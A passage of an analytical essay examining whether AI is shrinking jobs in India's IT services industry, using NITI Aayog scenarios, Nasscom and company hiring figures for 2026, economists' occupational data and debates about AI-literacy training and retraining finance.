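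Much of the difference between the two scenarios depends on two growth rates. NITI Aayog expects IT services revenue to grow by 3 to 9 per cent a year, and the price of one full-time worker's labour to rise by 5 to 8 per cent a year as AI and more senior teams make each worker more valuable. Revenue is that price times the number of workers, so headcount changes each year by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *p*), where *g* is the growth rate of revenue and *p* that of the price. Over six years, headcount shrinks by about 25 per cent with the slowest revenue growth and the fastest price rise, and grows by about 25 per cent with the fastest revenue growth and the slowest price rise. Starting from 8 million workers in 2025, that gives 6 million and 10 million in 2031, the same as the two scenarios. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that both scenarios are extremes.

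Something in between looks more likely. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) put revenue growth for the whole technology industry at 6.1 per cent in the financial year to March 2026. At that rate, the same calculation gives 7.2 to 8.5 million technology workers in 2031, roughly the number India started with.

In this model, training could either add or reduce jobs. Better skills may win India more business, but they also raise the price of each worker, so the same revenue supports fewer workers. Employment also depends on factors that have little to do with skills, such as geopolitical instability and competition from AI companies in the clients' own countries. The high scenario for customer service relies on translation and accent software that would let Indian agents take calls companies used to handle closer to home,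 but a voicebot could take many of those calls instead.

The productivity figures behind the report probably need updating too, because they come from pilots that took place before AI agents could regularly finish a day's engineering work. The consultancy BCG, which helped NITI Aayog with the report, observed more than 35 client pilots and found gains of 10 to 20 per cent in software development overall and 50 to 60 per cent for simple applications.

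The report gives Assisi's advice some support. It puts the supply of AI talent in India at half of demand and forecasts that demand will grow from 800,000–850,000 people in 2024 to over 1.25 million in 2026. So there is room for people who learn the right skills, but only for about 400,000 more over two years.

The report's example of a junior tester is less encouraging. Rekha, an invented character in Pune, designs and runs test cases, which AI can easily do. Analysing a client's requirements is safer work, but juniors like her rarely get to do it. She can read about it in the evenings, as Assisi would advise, but can't practise it until a manager gives her the chance.

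### Warnings and reassurances from business

Saurabh Mukherjea, the founder of Marcellus Investment Managers, believes that India's middle class is at its most vulnerable since 1991. He and Nandita Rajhansa, an analyst at his firm, explained the argument of their new book on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, *India's Middle Class Hits a Breaking Point* (Vaishnav, Mukherjea and Rajhansa, 2026). Mukherjea described an office in suburban Mumbai where 100 people monitor 30,000 cash machines on screens. By his count, they do the work of 60,000 security guards, two for each machine. Marcellus had invested in the company, and Mukherjea remembered being thrilled about the profits for around two minutes before he thought of the guards.

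As an employer, Rajhansa sees no need for an intern, because Anthropic's model Claude now does the work she would once have hired one to do, at about a tenth of the cost. This is a problem for Assisi's advice, because an intern who had learned to use Claude would offer Rajhansa a skill she already has.

Her evidence on pay is weaker. She said that, according to income tax data, earnings among people who make between 500,000 and 10 million rupees a year had grown by only 0.4 per cent a year over a decade. A fixed bracket almost automatically shows slow growth, because each worker whose pay passes 500,000 rupees joins at the bottom and pulls the average down. Everyone can get a raise while the average barely moves. Pay by occupation is a better measure. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used the government's labour force survey and found that professionals'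 median pay rose by 22.6 per cent after inflation between 2018–19 and 2025. The pay of technicians and associate professionals, the next occupational group down, fell by about 20 per cent.

Mukherjea's advice is similar to Assisi's but more drastic. He says graduates should not expect a job and will have to become entrepreneurs. He also points to a shortage of semiconductor designers. India has about 150,000 and, by his estimate, needs around half a million. Naming a specific skill is more useful than telling people to keep learning, though few laid-off software testers could become chip designers quickly.

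Executives who sell IT services have been more optimistic. In February 2026 the chief executive of TCS said that AI would add work. He had good reason to reassure people that month, because a selloff had just cut the value of Indian IT shares by about $44 billion, as Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* reported. He may well be right, but a company can take on more work without employing more people, and TCS had laid off nearly 20,000 employees the year before.

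Nithin Kamath, who founded the brokerage Zerodha and was not selling IT services, estimated in 2023 that software could take over more than a fifth of his firm's jobs. His estimate fits Assisi's 2017 warning to stockbrokers, but it was a guess about what the software could do, and Kamath had not cut those jobs.

### Did 1.5 million jobs a year disappear?

The most dramatic claim about Indian IT comes from an interview in Outlook India. According to this claim, IT services absorbed all of the roughly 1.5 million decent engineers who graduated each year until 2020, but those jobs have fallen to "almost zero" in the past three years. Mukherjea gave a looser version on the podcast, saying that the industry added a million jobs a year, sometimes 1.5 million, until about 2015, and that the growth has since disappeared.

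Separating net growth from gross hiring helps to check this. Net growth is the change in a firm's number of employees. Gross hiring counts everyone the firm takes on, including replacements for people who left.

The industry is growing slowly, adding a net 135,000 or so jobs a year, or about 2.3 per cent. According to Nasscom figures in the Deccan Chronicle article, it employed 5.67 million people in the 2024 financial year and 5.8 million in 2025, and is expected to employ 5.95 million in 2026.

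It also cannot ever have added 1.5 million a year, because four years at that pace would account for the entire workforce. The figure is also inconsistent with Mukherjea's own numbers. He said that Nasscom's growth rate was 10 to 12 per cent 15 years ago, and 12 per cent of even today's workforce is only about 714,000. Ahmed and colleagues found that India gained 2.4 million wage jobs for software, database and network professionals across all industries between 2018–19 and 2025, or around 350,000 a year.

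IT firms hire many more people each year than they add to their workforce. At TCS and HCLTech, another big IT firm, about 13 per cent of staff leave each year. If the whole industry is similar, roughly 750,000 people leave their employers annually, and firms must hire nearly 900,000 to replace them and grow by 135,000. Many of those hires move from one IT firm to another, so the hiring total overstates the openings for newcomers.

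Mukherjea is right that growth has slowed sharply, but the drop from 1.5 million to nothing didn't happen. He says the slowdown began around 2016–17, well before ChatGPT, and admits that he and Rajhansa can't fully explain the timing.

The Outlook India interview also contains an optimistic forecast of 100 million white-collar gig jobs over the next decade. On the podcast, Mukherjea counted only 40 million middle-class taxpayers in India, so this forecast deserves at least as much suspicion as the pessimistic claim.

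### Hiring in 2026

Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the five largest IT services firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure was low mainly because of the TCS layoffs. Without them, the five firms would have added up to 23,000 people in those months of 2025, more than they did in 2026.

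TCS's headcount has now grown for three quarters in a row. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) puts it at 598,056 at the end of September, though the headline misstates the quarter's increase, which the article gives as 4,258. *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (IANS, 2026) reports a record headcount of 230,339, but the quarterly gain alone can mislead, because the company had lost 3,292 people in the previous quarter and grew by only 1.6 per cent over the year.

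Graduate hiring was surprisingly strong. HCLTech hired 6,136 graduates between July and September, up from 1,056 in the previous three months. Infosys hired 8,000 in the half-year, TCS about 10,000 and Wipro 1,000. Together, these four firms hired about 26,000 graduates, but the total headcount of the top five grew by only 16,000. Departures from the five must therefore have exceeded experienced hires by at least 10,000.

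That fits what Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard. She said layoffs outnumber replacements mostly among people with five to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing and support, where AI reduces routine work. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16 per cent a year, while overall IT hiring has fallen by 3 per cent. Sharma has a reason to stress the skills shortage, since staffing companies earn money from hiring, but the companies' own figures are consistent with her account.

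IT firms seem, at least for now, to be hiring the cheaper newcomers Assisi recommended in 2018, but older staff are harder to retrain. Sharma said that people who lose traditional jobs may not have the skills for the new ones. A manual tester with ten years' experience may therefore need Assisi's advice more than a graduate does, but find it harder to follow.

TCS and Infosys expect to hire 25,000 and 20,000 graduates respectively this financial year, and Wipro aims for at least 7,500. Together, these three companies, which are among India's biggest recruiters, account for 52,500 places, or about one for every 29 engineers who graduate each year. In February, Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said there was no question that campus hiring had "come down significantly".

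Employment may be faring worse across the whole industry than at the top five companies. In August, HAN Digital's *India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026) forecast fewer than 70,000 net additions between April and September, down from about 95,000 a year earlier. The forecast was based partly on information from over 350 companies.

### Why weak hiring isn't always AI

A firm may hire fewer people because AI lets its staff do more, or because it has fewer orders. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitical volatility alongside pressure from AI on prices and productivity. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports a similar mix, with recovery now likely only in the financial year starting in April 2027. AI can also cause some of the shortage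 of orders, since clients may delay projects they expect to cost less next year.

In Nasscom's figures, revenue grew by 6.1 per cent and the workforce by 2.3 per cent, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.7 per cent. It should have risen faster if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale. The increase is below even the 5 per cent at the bottom of NITI Aayog's range for the price of labour. Falling prices could hide some of the effect, though, because a worker who completes 20 per cent more tasks at a 15 per cent lower price brings in only 2 per cent more revenue.

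Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight told Business Standard that headcount at the top firms still grows roughly in line with revenue. If he is right, weak sales explain most of the weak hiring there.

Headcount can also leave out work that has moved outside a company. Tougher US visa policies have pushed Indian firms to use more subcontractors, who don't count as employees. If an American bank moves its software work from TCS to its own office in Bengaluru, TCS may shrink while India keeps the jobs. Headcount can also overstate how much work a company has. TCS said it had invested in a larger "bench", the trade's word for paid staff waiting for a project, so some of its new employees may not have much to do yet.

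National statistics are too coarse to isolate the effect of AI. To do that, an economist would need to compare similar teams at the same firm before and after some of them adopted it. In a brief, the Isaac Centre for Public Policy (ICPP) compared unemployment in countries with more and less exposure to language models. It included a placebo test, which checks whether an apparent effect was already there before its supposed cause. The more exposed countries had followed an unusual path even before 2018, so later differences may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. ICPP concludes that national unemployment rates can't be used to detect the short-run effects of these models.

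The evidence from the United States is better. *AI and the vanishing first job* (Pokharna, 2026), an opinion piece in The Pioneer, cites research by Anthropic and Stanford University that found no large rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI, but slower hiring of young workers. Pokharna expects the same in India, where graduate unemployment is already 11.2 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent overall.

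### The missing middle

Three economists at Ashoka University, Kanika Mahajan, Anisha Sharma and Mansi Wadhwa, argued in their August op-ed for ICPP that AI won't create India's jobs crisis but could deepen it. Survey data in a paper they wrote with Ayesha Ahmed (Ahmed and colleagues) illustrate the existing crisis. India added about 104 million jobs between 2018–19 and 2025, but more than 40 million were in agriculture, nearly all of them self-employment. Outside farming, wage jobs grew most for labourers and cleaners and to a lesser extent for professionals, with little growth in the occupations in between.

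The paper then ranks occupations by exposure to AI, using two indices. One rates how well AI can match the abilities a job needs, and the other rates how much AI can speed up the job's tasks. The least exposed fifth of occupations increased its share of workers by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the index. The most exposed fifth, which includes software, gained 0.6 points, and moderately exposed occupations gained almost nothing.

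So exposure has not meant job losses so far, which seems to support Assisi's view that he is "not very afraid". But more than half of the period studied was before ChatGPT's release, and the indices rely on American descriptions of jobs. They also can't distinguish a job that AI makes easier from one that it makes unnecessary. The paper warns that the same occupations could look very different within a few years.

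India has few mid-level jobs that displaced professionals could take for a while. A software engineer who loses her job to AI may therefore have to choose between another profession highly exposed to AI and work far below her education. This weakens Assisi's argument, which assumes that people who adapt will have jobs to move into.

The paper partly supports his low opinion of his own finance degree. The extra pay that comes with a college education fell by about 4 percentage points between 2018–19 and 2025, so degrees have lost only some of their value.

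### Which tasks firms hand over

The Takshashila Institution argued in 2024 that there was reason for calm because companies adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve. In its framework, a company lists the tasks AI can do, keeps those where the technology is mature and pays for itself, and then removes those where mistakes would be too harmful or too hard to detect. Expected harm is the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. Unions, regulators and nervous managers may block the automation of some of the remaining tasks.

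The funnel classified routine IT production support, such as monitoring systems and resolving basic tickets, as work to be replaced. It classified writing and testing code as work to be augmented, partly because errors could create security holes. The method still makes sense, but its results change as models improve. Lower error rates reduce the expected harm, so a firm that needed an engineer to check every change in 2024 may now check only the risky ones. The framework predicts large-scale displacement over time, and two years have already passed.

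IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) describes a newer framework from the engineering institute IIT Madras. The framework separates jobs in which AI does most of the skilled work and a human mainly validates it from those in which the human remains in charge and uses AI as a tool. Assisi has tried both, the first with his GPT-4 newsletter and the second with dictation. The researchers found that every job in their sample had changed and that none had simply disappeared, although jobs that no longer existed would have been hard to include in the sample.

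webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) reports the paper's warning that AI could automate juniors' routine tasks and change their responsibilities even where their jobs remain. Checking a model's output is a difficult first job, because a graduate asked to check code hasn't yet written enough of it to know what usually goes wrong. Even Assisi's experienced team missed errors in the GPT-4 newsletter.

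### AI literacy as public policy

Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the training company AI&Beyond, would turn Assisi's advice to individuals into a national programme. In *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (Ranjan and Bindra, 2026), a Carnegie India interview, he compared AI literacy to learning English, since a person who can read doesn't need training for every novel. The comparison is useful because AI products change quickly, and someone who had learned only the menus of a 2023 chatbot would have to retrain.

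Bindra sells AI-literacy boot camps, so he has a commercial interest in the shortage of AI literacy he describes. He was candid about the results, though, and said adoption in the enterprises he visits was still "abysmally low" more than three years after ChatGPT's release. About half a million people had registered for a government course his company made, but he could say only that "a bunch of them" had taken it. NITI Aayog similarly reports that an industry programme run with Microsoft enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates in virtual internships but had low completion rates.

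Ahmed and colleagues prefer training tied to particular occupations, especially where wage jobs are growing. Bindra's approach is similar in practice, since his boot camp for a personnel manager at a cement company differs from the one for a banker. The economists' focus on growing occupations is an important addition because AI skills alone don't create jobs.

Bindra also quoted a Swedish saying, "We don't protect jobs, we protect workers." Protecting workers means that someone has to pay for the months between jobs, but Mukherjea pointed out that India has no social safety net that will really save people.

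The Takshashila Institution proposed a "career impact bond" to pay for retraining. Investors lend people money for training, and perhaps for living costs, and borrowers repay only if they then find a job that pays above a set amount. A laid-off tester could retrain without risking financial ruin, and investors would have reason to choose courses that lead to work. But investors would also have reason to favour young graduates from good colleges over a 45-year-old tester, so the government might have to take on the riskier loans. If there were few suitable jobs, most borrowers would never repay and investors would stop lending.
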